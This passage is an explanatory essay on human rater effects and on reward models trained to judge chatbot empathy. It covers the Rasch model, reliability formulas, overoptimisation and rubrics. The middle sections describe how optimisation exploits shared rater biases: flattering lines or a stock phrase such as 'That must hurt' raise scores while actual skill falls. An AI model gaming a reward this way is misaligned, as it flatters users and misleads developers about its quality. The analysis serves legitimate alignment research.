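Halo concerns how one rater's scores relate to each other, while severity and leniency concern whether those scores are consistently lower or higher than other raters' scores. Eckes's *Rater effects* reports that researchers generally consider severity the most pervasive and harmful rater error. That makes sense for examinations, where a harsh examiner can fail a candidate whom another would pass. Severity matters less for rewards built on comparisons than for rewards built on scores, such as rubric totals.

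Central tendency is the habit of staying near the middle of the scale. A rater who gives almost every reply a 3 out of 5 hides most of the differences between replies, as does one who gives almost every reply a 5. Tumeh, Fekri and Almolla (2026), in *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, describe an analysis of 40,027 evaluations of nurse anaesthetists. Most of the lost information came from raters who gave everyone the top score on every item and from raters who never gave it. In a related analysis, adjusting for leniency changed where 88 percent of the nurses stood in the ranking. Nobody checked either ranking against the nurses' actual competence, so we don't know how many nurses the raw ranking ranked wrongly.

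Raters also react to particular people in ways that other raters don't share. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) measured how much all such personal tendencies affect ratings, using two groups of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. Having that many raters per person made it possible to separate what raters agreed on from what was peculiar to one of them. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) later analysed two large sets of similar ratings with a different statistical method.

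| Source of variation in the ratings | Scullen, first group | Scullen, second group | Hoffman, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual rater | 62% | 53% | 55% |
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% | 10.5% |
| The rater's position (boss, peer or subordinate) | small | small | 22% |
| Random error and unexplained variation | 11% | 18% | 14.5% |

The two papers differ on the middle rows. Hoffman and colleagues argue that the earlier method attributed to performance variation that was due to the rater's position. If they are right, performance explains even less than Scullen and colleagues thought. Both papers find that the individual rater matters most. In a later study of supervisors' ratings, Jackson and co-workers put rater-related effects above 49 percent.

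Some of this may not be error. It includes severity and halo, but Hoffman and colleagues point out that it may also include valid differences in perspective, since two colleagues can see different sides of the same manager. This explanation is weaker for people who rate chatbot replies, because they all read the same text, but they can still want different things from a reply, as the promotion example showed. The part due to leniency alone can also be small, as it was among the HealthBench physicians.

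### How to remove a rater's severity

Examination boards often use the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, to separate a performance from the severity of whoever marked it. In its basic form it is

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

The left side compares two chances: that rater *j* gives response *n* a score of *k* on criterion *i*, and that the rater gives it the next score down. If the result is 0, the two scores are equally likely. If it is 1, the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely. The unit is called a logit, and all four terms on the right use it:

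- *θ* is the quality of the response, which is what the developer wants to know.
- *δ* is the difficulty of the criterion. If few replies do well on showing understanding, that criterion has a high *δ*.
- *ρ* is the severity of the rater, positive for a harsh rater and negative for a lenient one.
- *τ* is the threshold, or how hard it is to get from one particular score to the next.

Suppose two raters judge how well replies respond to the feelings of the woman who lost the promotion, on a scale from 1 to 3. The criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the thresholds are −1 for reaching a 2 and +1 for reaching a 3. The listening reply has a quality of 1 and the planning reply a quality of 0. The harsh rater, with a severity of 1, happens to be assigned the listening reply, and the lenient rater, with a severity of −1, is assigned the planning reply.

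For the listening reply, quality minus severity is 1 − 1 = 0. Subtracting the thresholds gives log-odds of 1 for scoring 2 rather than 1, and −1 for scoring 3 rather than 2. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2.7 : 1, and the expected score is 2.0. For the planning reply, quality minus severity is 0 + 1 = 1, the ratio is 1 : 7.4 : 7.4, and the expected score is 2.4.

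| | Quality | Rater's severity | Expected score | Expected score from a rater of zero severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening reply | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Planning reply | 0 | −1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The raw scores rank the worse reply first, and adjusting for rater severity reverses the order. The raters' severities aren't known beforehand, so the model estimates them from replies that both raters have scored. If the harsh rater averages 1.6 on a large set of middling replies and the lenient rater averages 2.4 on the same set, a severity gap of two logits accounts for the difference.

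Without that overlap the correction fails, because a low average could come from a harsh rater or a bad batch of replies. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues had 11,143 online workers label 50,070 social media comments. To create overlap, they gave each worker six comments from a common reference set along with 20 ordinary ones, and they made the batches of ordinary comments overlap too. They then trained a language model to predict the labels, with each worker's estimated severity as an extra input.

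Raters can differ in severity much more than the people they rate differ in quality. In *Application of the Multi-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate the Chief Resident Selection* (Lewis, Chen and Newman, 2021), 40 trainee doctors rated four colleagues on 16 qualities, including respectfulness and willingness to accept criticism. The four colleagues' estimated standings fell within one logit of each other, while the raters' severity ranged from about −4 to 3.4 logits.

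The basic model also assumes that each rater has one fixed severity, although *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* notes that real raters probably fluctuate. It gives all raters the same thresholds, so it cannot represent central tendency, the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. A common extension lets the thresholds vary by rater. A rater with this habit then has a low threshold for entering the middle scores and a high one for leaving them.

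### A test on ratings of AI

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (2026), Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the extended model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for a 2020 study of AI-written summaries. The ratings covered summaries of 639 news articles from 19 sources, mostly language models but also human writers and a simple method that copied an article's first three sentences. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

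For the 371 summaries that two raters scored, agreement measured by weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. The two raters gave the same factual accuracy score 68.5 percent of the time, but kappa was low partly because raters gave the top score so often. Some raters were consistently lenient and others consistently severe. Rater 10 was severe and also used the middle of the scale unusually often.

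The correction changed which systems ranked highest. On raw averages, the top language model was T5, which was trained on example summaries, followed by another model trained on example news summaries and then one trained with RLHF. After correction, two RLHF models ranked first and second, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the raters who scored the leading RLHF model, including Rater 10, were severe.

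If the new ranking is right, a developer relying on raw averages would have picked the wrong model. There are reasons to doubt the ranking, though. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they took on, which should already have spread harsh and lenient raters fairly evenly across the systems. The researchers also had to fit a separate model for each system, because a joint model would not work with these data. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so some of the changes in ranking could come from the scales rather than the summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept. The study is better evidence that conclusions about AI systems can depend on how the analysis handles rater differences than it is for the corrected ranking.

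### When all the raters make the same mistake

The many-facet model estimates a rater's severity by comparing that rater with others, so it can't detect an error that they all make. If every rater adds a bonus *b* to a response because of some feature, such as a confident tone, *θ* + *b* replaces *θ* in the equation, and no set of ratings can show how much of the sum is quality. In the promotion example, if both raters added 1.5 logits to the planning reply because it sounds confident, the model would estimate its quality at 1.5, above the listening reply's 1, and the ratings would fit the model just as well as before.

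Shared leniency is less of a problem. If all raters are too generous by the same amount, as Kumar's crowdworkers were to some extent in scoring empathy, every reply's score rises and the ranking stays the same. A shared error is more harmful when it raises the scores of only some replies, because a reward model can then learn to reward the feature that led raters to score them too high.

High agreement between raters does not rule out systematic error, as Niu, Bradley and colleagues warn in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*. Tumeh and colleagues describe an example from ten nursing homes, where independent raters of staff agreed significantly with each other but their scores still showed leniency and halo. Conversely, Kennedy and colleagues point out that a harsh rater and a lenient rater should give the same comment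 different scores, and that the model can combine their ratings into a good measure as long as each rater is consistent.

Raters can also share a halo error. The ratings from students who saw the cold instructor shifted in the same direction, so averaging them would not have produced a neutral view of his accent. The experiment did not show whether something similar happens when there is a right answer.

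In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether raters miss more factual errors when an answer sounds assertive. They instructed language models to answer more or less assertively, had crowdworkers mark the errors, and compared the results with a smaller set of more careful annotations. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. The models date from 2023 and wrote less well than current ones, but there is no obvious reason why better prose would make raters more careful.

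Later studies found similar biases. Zhou and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), examined datasets of human preferences used to train chatbots and found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues, in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Neither study shows that all readers respond this way, but a bias is shared if most readers have it.

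Hosking and colleagues could expose the error because someone could check the facts. Nobody can look up whether a reply to the woman was empathetic, so a similar error in ratings of empathy would be harder to catch. The experiments suggest looking for one by changing the suspected feature and keeping the rest of the reply fixed. A developer could add "That must hurt" to the start of the planning reply, leave the advice unchanged, and ask new raters how good the advice is. If the advice gets a higher score, the raters are giving credit for the opening.

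## Can a reward model be more accurate than the people who trained it?

A reward model can be more accurate than any one of its raters, because it learns from thousands of judgments and the raters' unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out. It cannot correct a mistake that nearly all the raters make, because the ratings contain no sign that it is a mistake. A reward model that scores ordinary replies well may also become much less accurate once a language model learns to write replies that maximise its score.

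When many people rate, their individual leanings cancel out like random error, so the earlier four-part breakdown of a rating can be reduced to three parts: skill, shared bias and independent error. Suppose strangers rate the empathy of a large set of replies. Skill accounts for 0.20 of the variance in their ratings, shared bias for 0.15 and independent error for 0.65, and the three parts are unrelated. Any two raters share the skill and bias parts, so their ratings correlate at 0.35, which is the reliability of a single rater. That is slightly higher than the psychiatrists' reliability for active listening in Jafari's study.

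### Independent error averages out

If *k* people rate the same reply, the part their ratings have in common stays in the average, and its variance is still *r*. Each rater's independent error has a variance of 1 − *r*, and averaging *k* of them reduces this to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the average is the common part's share of the total:

$$r_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

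This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which also gave the earlier figures for panels of raters. When *r* is 0.35, the reliability is 1.75/2.40, or 0.73, for five raters and 7/7.65, or 0.92, for 20.

Developers often collect only one judgment per comparison, so the reward model has to average across different comparisons. If thousands of replies acknowledge the person's feelings and thousands do not, the model can use all the judgments together to estimate how much raters value acknowledgement, even though each judgment is noisy. This works only if the model learns the pattern rather than memorising individual judgments.

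Careless choices cancel too. Suppose a careful rater would prefer the listening reply with probability *P*, but a fraction *e* of the time the rater's attention slips and the opposite choice goes into the data. The listening reply then wins with probability

$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

With *e* at 0.2, a preference of 0.88 becomes 0.73, one of 0.73 becomes 0.64, and an even split stays even. As long as *e* is below one half, a higher *P* always gives a higher *P′*, so the slips never change which reply comes out ahead. They do make the differences look smaller, so a Bradley–Terry gap of 1 becomes about 0.57. The lead over 50 percent is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, so settling a close contest takes about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many judgments, or 2.8 times here.

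The experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that reversed a third of the labels tested an easier case than this. It generated the noise with the Bradley–Terry formula, so most reversals fell on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong label does the least harm.

Psychologists found long before language models that a model of a person's judgments can beat the person. They ask a judge, such as a clinician, to make many predictions from the same few pieces of evidence, fit a simple equation to the judge's own answers, and then use the equation in the judge's place. This is known as judgmental bootstrapping. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, worked out when the equation should predict better than the clinician it came from. The argument uses the lens model, which breaks down the correlation between a judge's predictions and the true outcomes:

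$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_s^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$$

- *R<sub>e</sub>* is how well the best linear equation predicts the outcome from the evidence.
- *G* is how closely the judge's way of weighing the evidence matches that best equation.
- *R<sub>s</sub>* is how consistently the judge sticks to that way of weighing it.
- *C* is how far the judge's departures from it pick up something real that the equation misses.

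An equation fitted to the judge is perfectly consistent, so *R<sub>s</sub>* becomes 1 and the last term disappears. The equation's accuracy is therefore *G* × *R<sub>e</sub>*. Suppose *G* is 0.8, *R<sub>e</sub>* is 0.6 and *R<sub>s</sub>* is 0.75. If the judge's departures from the equation are only inconsistency (*C* = 0), the judge's accuracy is 0.36 and the equation's is 0.48. But if *C* is 0.3, the judge's accuracy is 0.52, which is higher than the equation's.

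Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies covering 52 prediction tasks. The equation was more accurate than the judge in 42 of them, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gains were between 0.16 and 0.24 when students estimated marathon times from runners' profiles, but there was no gain in four weather-forecasting tasks. The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, although this pattern disappeared when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error.

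These results show that removing inconsistency can help, but they are weak evidence about empathy. Only four of the tasks used a subjective standard, such as another physician's opinion, and the average gain on those was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25. Dawes's *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* also found that equations with far from ideal weights outperform clinical intuition. Some of the gain may therefore come from adding up the evidence the same way every time, regardless of what the judge knew.

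The *C* term matters more for tacit skills than for marathon times. If a good rater senses that "How are you doing tonight?" is right for this woman but wrong for someone else, an equation with six criteria will discard that insight as inconsistency. A reward model may keep some of it, because its input is the whole conversation and it can learn patterns that nobody has listed. But if an insight appears only a few times in the data, the model can't distinguish it from a rater's mistake.

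### Shared bias stays

Now suppose the careless rater picks the longer reply, rather than choosing at random, whenever attention slips, again 20 percent of the time. If careful raters prefer the shorter reply 55 percent of the time, it wins only 0.8 × 55, or 44 percent, of its comparisons. The longer reply now ranks higher, and collecting more comparisons will only make this wrong ranking more certain.

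The same thing happens with scores. In the invented ratings, the correlation between the average of *k* raters and the skill is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{0.35 + 0.65/k}}$$

The table shows how this grows with more raters. Its last column gives the chance that the average is higher for the more skilful of two randomly chosen replies, assuming that all the parts follow a normal distribution.

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Correlation with skill | Picks the more skilful reply |
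|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 72% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 76% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.76 | 77% |

The correlation cannot exceed the square root of 0.20/0.35, or 0.76. A reward model that learned the raters' common view perfectly would reach this limit, making it clearly more accurate than a single rater, whose correlation is 0.45. It would still choose the less skilful reply almost a quarter of the time.

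A developer who has only the ratings can't tell where the ceiling is, because the reliability column would be the same whether the 0.35 were all skill or all shared bias. The ceiling would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, where the reward model would have learned nothing about empathy.

Giving more weight to better raters doesn't correct mistakes that most raters share. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that starts with the majority's answers and estimates each rater's ability from how often they agree with those answers. It then gives more weight to the raters it estimates are better, updates the answers and repeats. On six datasets with known answers, the method performed more consistently than most of the alternatives, though it wasn't the best on every dataset. It assumes that each item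 has one true label and that most raters can usually find it. If most raters are wrong in the same way, the method will rate the few who are right as unreliable and give their answers less weight.

### Optimisation looks for the errors

So far, the reward has only had to score replies that already exist. Training searches for replies with high scores, and a reply can have a high score because it is skilful, because the raters overrate it, or both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which skill and error are independent and follow normal distributions:

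$$\text{skill's share of a gain in score} = \frac{\text{Var(skill)}}{\text{Var(skill)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

Averaging the scores of unlimited raters leaves shared bias as the only error, so skill makes up 0.20/0.35, or about 57 percent, of any gain in the average score. Bias makes up the other 43 percent. For a single rater's score, only 20 percent of a gain is skill.

Suppose a developer generates 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest averaged score. Its skill will be, on average, 1.9 standard deviations above that of a typical reply, compared with 2.5 if the developer could choose by skill directly. The reward therefore exaggerates the improvement, but in this simple case increasing the reward always increases skill too.

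It can be much worse if the raters have a rare but very large blind spot. Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 1, and raters judge it perfectly except that one reply in a thousand contains a flattering line that adds 10 to its score. The table shows what happens when a developer chooses the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets.

| Replies to choose from | Average score of the chosen reply | Average skill of the chosen reply | Skill's share |
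|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 13% |

With 100 replies, the flattering line rarely appears, and the choice nearly always depends on skill. With 1,000, the line usually appears, and a reply containing it wins however good the rest is. The winning reply's score more than doubles, while its skill falls. Yet someone who checked the raters on a random sample of replies would have found them right 99.9 percent of the time.

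In this example the bonus is always 10, so skill slowly recovers as a larger set offers more flattering replies to choose among. If a longer search keeps finding rarer lines with even larger bonuses, skill's share of the score can fall towards zero. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when the error is independent of skill and has a sufficiently heavier tail than skill does, replies with extremely high scores are on average no more skilful than replies chosen at random.

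They also found that the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model may not prevent this. The penalty depends on how much the whole distribution of replies changes, so a model that behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally writes a reply with an enormous reward can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no drift. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. When the error is light-tailed and independent of skill, relaxing the penalty can raise skill without limit.

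Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by examining the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A reward with a maximum, such as a rubric total, also rules out the extreme case. Neither fact is very reassuring, because the bonus in the table had a maximum too, and the favourable theorem requires errors to be independent of skill, which the researchers doubt they are.

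Raters' errors in judging empathy probably depend on the writer's skill. Raters may like "That must hurt" because people who listen well often say it. Among replies written by people, the phrase would then be a fairly good sign of empathy, and a reward model that rewarded it would be fairly accurate. But once a language model has learned to open every reply with the phrase, it no longer indicates whether the rest of the reply is any good.

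### What experiments on overoptimisation have found

Overoptimisation is the point at which the learned reward keeps rising but the true quality falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of people, so that they could look up the "true" reward whenever they liked. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. In reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

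$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model has drifted from its starting point, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The true reward rises at first, peaks where log *d* equals *α*/*β* − 1, and then declines. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, which puts the peak later, and more data helped as well.

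The labels in that experiment had no noise or bias, because the large model's scores were defined as the truth. The decline came entirely from the smaller reward models' mistakes, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to replies unlike those in the smaller models' training data. They acknowledge that real raters add another source of error when their choices don't match what they really want. For social skills, bias shared by raters therefore adds to the error the experiment measured.

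Collecting new ratings during training is a common remedy. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the optimisation into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds *βd* log *k* to the final true reward, so each extra round helps less than the one before. New raters will also have the same bias as the old ones, so new rounds can correct the reward model's mistakes about what raters like, but they can't correct how raters misjudge empathy.

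Later work has filled in the picture. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve describes those methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the effect of the amount of data. The best true reward that training can reach grows roughly as

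$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on drift. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent. Letting the model drift much further than log *M* brings no more true reward and risks overoptimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a reward model needs more than accuracy on a fixed test. The study used story writing, which, like empathy, has no right answer for a computer to check. The researchers trained smaller AI judges to predict the choices of a large reference model, which had been trained on Reddit votes about stories. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference model more often on a fixed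 set of stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the same reference model.

In one case, a writer trained by a tuned reasoning judge rose to 803 points on an Elo scale, the system used to rank chess players, and then fell to 501. By then, a writer trained by an untuned version of the same judge had reached 542, even though the tuned judge agreed with the reference on 83 percent of the fixed pairs and the untuned judge on only 60 percent.

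The researchers also trained the reasoning judges differently from the non-reasoning ones, so the experiment does not show that reasoning is harmful. The reference is also a model, and it matched the Reddit votes on only 79 percent of new pairs. A smaller check with a different reference was inconclusive. Still, a developer who picked judges by test accuracy would usually have ended up with a worse writer by the experiment's own standard.

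### When people want different things

Averaging raters' judgments makes sense when they disagree because some of them are mistaken. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) argues for treating disagreement as noise when a question has one right answer, and keeping it as information when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. People want to hear different things after losing a promotion, so disagreement about this is worth keeping.

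Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyzed how ordinary preference learning handles such differences. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the choice. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks replies by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each reply by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any reply any score.

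Suppose 60 percent of people in the woman's position want comfort and 40 percent want advice. Besides the listening and planning replies, the data include a curt plan: "Talk to your manager. Update your CV." The table shows how much each reply would help each group on a scale from 0 to 10, and how often it wins if everyone picks the reply that would help them more.

| Reply | Wants comfort (60%) | Wants advice (40%) | Average benefit | Comparisons won |
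|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 60% |
| Planning | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 70% |
| Curt plan | 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 20% |

The listening reply has the highest average benefit, and 60 percent of people prefer it to either of the others. But the reward model ranks the planning reply first, because everyone prefers it to the curt plan, which raises its win count. Without the curt plan in the data, the listening reply would come first. The ranking of two good replies can therefore depend on which bad ones the developer happened to include.

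Now suppose the people who want advice would get nothing from the listening reply (0) and a great deal from the planning reply (10). Each group still ranks the three replies in the same order, so every choice in the data stays the same. But the average benefit is now 4.8 for listening and 7.6 for planning, so the planning reply really is the best one to give everybody. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only choices can always recover the average benefit. Numerical scores could, because they record how much better one reply is than another, but some raters score more harshly than others, which is a problem that comparisons avoid.

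This trouble comes from groups of people who differ consistently, not from independent error. The paper shows that if each reply's ratings vary around its average benefit in the same random way, preference learning ranks the replies correctly.

Knowing which group the woman belongs to would also help more than choosing a better way to combine the groups. In the table, the best single reply has an average benefit of 6.8, while giving each person the reply that suits them would raise the average to 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7, or 7.6. The conversation often reveals the hidden context through a clue such as "What should I do?", and when it doesn't, the model can ask.

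#### Rewards that keep the differences

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but the model had no information about which criterion applied to each comparison. One version of the method attributed 89 percent of the variation in scores to the replies themselves when given only the helpfulness data, 77 percent when given only the harmlessness data, and 53 percent when given both. The drop with the mixed data showed that the model lacked information that affected the scores.

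The range can also make a reward more cautious. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score 25 percent of the time. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, this fell to 13 percent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent.

For empathy, a wide range of scores would be a useful warning that people respond to a reply very differently. It would not show why, because careless rating widens the range as real differences do. Cautiously choosing replies by the low end of the range could also backfire, because it favours replies that nobody strongly dislikes. In a conversation about a lost promotion, that might mean a bland reply that helps no one much.

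Personalised reward models predict a particular person's ratings. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) had 24 trained annotators rate conversations between users and chatbots about a cloud-computing service. An AI system answered nine questions about each conversation, and a small neural network used the answers to predict each annotator's ratings. Some of the network's parameters were shared across annotators, and others were specific to each one. Its predictions of overall satisfaction were typically within half a point of the annotator's rating on a four-point scale, about twice as accurate as the AI system's unadjusted scores.

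This shows that a model can learn individual differences from a modest amount of data, since the average annotator had rated about 31 conversations. But the researchers used the predictions only for evaluation and did not train a chatbot on them, and technical support is very different from comforting someone. Some of what the network learned is how each annotator uses the scale. A personalised reward also learns a person's errors, so someone who overrates flattery would get more of it. And the same woman may want company one day and a plan the next, and no profile of her can determine which she wants at a given moment.

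### When the answer is yes

When reliability is low, a fairly crude reward model can be more accurate than any one of the people who trained it and still be a poor judge of empathy. A single rater's scores correlate at √*r* with the consensus, meaning the average of unlimited raters, where *r* is the reliability of one rater's scores. At a reliability of 0.35, that correlation is 0.59. If a reward model's mistakes are unrelated to skill, it is more accurate than a single rater whenever its correlation with the consensus is higher than the rater's. The size of the bias that raters share doesn't affect this threshold, because the bias limits the rater and the reward model equally.

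For a reward model to be a good judge as well, more has to be true:

- Most of what the raters have in common must be skill. The ratings cannot show this, so it takes outside evidence, such as the single-feature experiments described earlier.
- The raters' remaining mistakes must not consistently favour one kind of reply.
- Any real differences in what people want must be visible in the conversation, or small enough to ignore.
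- The replies it scores must resemble those that the raters judged.

Optimisation undermines the last of these conditions even if it held when training began. A developer can check for this by pausing training at intervals, asking new raters to judge the model's current outputs, and comparing their choices with the reward model's. If agreement has fallen since the start, the reward model has become worse at predicting raters' choices, but steady agreement doesn't rule out a problem, because the raters and the reward model may both be overrating the same phrase.

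## Do detailed rubrics make ratings of social skill more trustworthy?

A rubric replaces one overall impression with a list of criteria and describes what earns each score. This is an obvious remedy if raters give too much credit for a phrase like "That must hurt". Rubrics can help raters agree, especially when the raters practise using them together. But several carefully written rubrics have failed to produce agreement, and a rubric that succeeds may do so by leaving out the part of the skill that is hardest to rate.

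### From an impression to a scale

"Demonstrates understanding" is one of the items on which communication experts agreed least in Kumar's study. If the item comes with nothing but a scale from 1 to 5, each rater has to decide what understanding looks like and how much of it earns a 4. A developer could narrow the item to whether the reply shows a grasp of what happened and what it means to this person, and then give each score a description and a sample. For the woman who lost a promotion to a colleague she had trained, the result might be:

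| Score | What earns it | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misreads what happened | "How nice for your colleague! Will you help him settle in?" |
| 2 | Offers sympathy that would fit any bad news | "I'm sorry to hear that. I hope things get better soon." |
| 3 | Restates what happened correctly | "So the promotion went to the colleague you trained." |
| 4 | Names a feeling that fits her situation | "That must hurt, especially when you taught him the job." |
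| 5 | Also suggests something she implied, and checks it with her | "That must hurt, after you taught him the job. Does it feel as if nobody noticed what you did?" |

Raters should find the lower scores easy to tell apart, because they can check the reply against what she wrote. But to give a 5, they have to decide whether the guess is good, and only she knows that. The table also underrates the reply "Oh no. After *you* trained him?" A close friend might say this, and it shows a perfect grasp of why the news hurts, but a rater who follows the table has to give it a 3 because it names no feeling.

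Psychologists call this a behaviourally anchored rating scale, a method Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall introduced in 1963. People who know the work first list the qualities that matter and describe good, middling and poor conduct for each. A second group matches the shuffled descriptions to the qualities, and the developers drop any description the group can't place consistently. Judges then score the remaining descriptions, and those that most judges score alike become the anchors. The sample for a score of 4 might be dropped, because many people would match it to validating her feelings.

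Anchors can also mislead raters. *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating* describes an experiment in which 180 people watched videotaped lectures and rated them on scales. Some of the anchors described things the lecturer had done that were unrepresentative of the lecture as a whole, and ratings shifted towards those anchors. The effect was the same whether people read the scale before or after watching, so the anchors probably distorted what people remembered rather than what they noticed. People who rate chatbot replies have the text in front of them and should be less prone to this. Still, a reply that opens with "That must hurt" and then ignores the woman resembles the sample for a 4, and a hurried rater may give it a 4 without checking the rest.

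Raters' general impression of a person may also affect their answers when they are asked only to record which acts took place. *Do behavioral observation scales measure observation?* cites memory research suggesting that people organise their recall of what someone did around their judgments of that person.

Anchored scales may work less well for raters who had no part in writing them. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed in One Setting and Used in Another* compares a scale of Smith and Kendall's type, developed elsewhere, with a simpler numerical one. Raters using the anchored scale agreed with each other slightly more, but they were more lenient and worse at telling good performers from poor ones. Developers create the same situation when they have experts write a rubric and crowdworkers apply it.

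### Written criteria without shared practice

At the University of Edinburgh, supervisors and second markers graded medical students' research projects on the same structured form. In *Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects*, McKinstry, Cameron and colleagues (2004) examined the grades of 399 students. Supervisors graded their own students' reports 0.42 points higher than the second markers did, on a scale where one point separates an A from an A−. Most supervisors were also second markers for other people's students, so they probably gave higher grades because they knew the student rather than because they were lenient in general.

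A supervisor's grades for a student's conduct of the project and for the report correlated at 0.75, as one would expect from a halo effect. McKinstry and colleagues conclude that there was no halo effect because a regression found no significant influence of one grade on the other, but a non-significant result is too weak to support that conclusion. Leniency towards one's own students matters little for chatbots, since raters have no such tie to the model. It is more worrying that the supervisor's and the second marker's grades for the same report correlated at only 0.28. The form left examiners a lot of room for interpretation, and nobody had formally trained them to use it.

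A more elaborate instrument did even worse. In *Direct Observation Assessment of Milestones*, Schott, Kedia and colleagues (2015) built a form for assessing emergency residents, doctors in specialist training, as they resuscitate a patient. Resuscitation requires communication and team management as well as medical skill. An expert panel took the form's wording almost directly from the national standards, and the researchers revised the form after trying it on 29 real cases. They then showed experienced faculty videos of three residents at different stages of training. Some raters used a checklist of 19 items, each marked as done adequately, partially or not at all. Others used nine rating scales anchored to the levels in the standards.

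Raters agreed poorly whether they used the checklist or the rating scales. Agreement on most checklist items was near zero, and kappa ranged from −0.04 to 0.25 even after the researchers excluded the answer "not applicable". The highest intraclass correlation on the rating scales was 0.13. On every scale, each resident received a 1 or 2 from at least one rater and a 3, 4 or 5 from another. Adjusting for strict and lenient raters did not improve agreement.

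Three residents are too few for a precise estimate of reliability, but the small sample probably doesn't explain such a wide spread of scores. A more likely explanation is that the checklist still required a difficult judgment. Raters had to decide what counts as "adequately", just as a rater of empathy has to decide what counts as a feeling that fits. The raters had watched a ten-minute video that introduced the form but did not teach them how to apply it.

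Other studies have had much better results, perhaps because they were better prepared. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating* reports reliability between raters above 0.9 for both a checklist and an anchored scale in simulated emergencies with children. It attributes good results to careful design, testing and rater training.

### Frame-of-reference training

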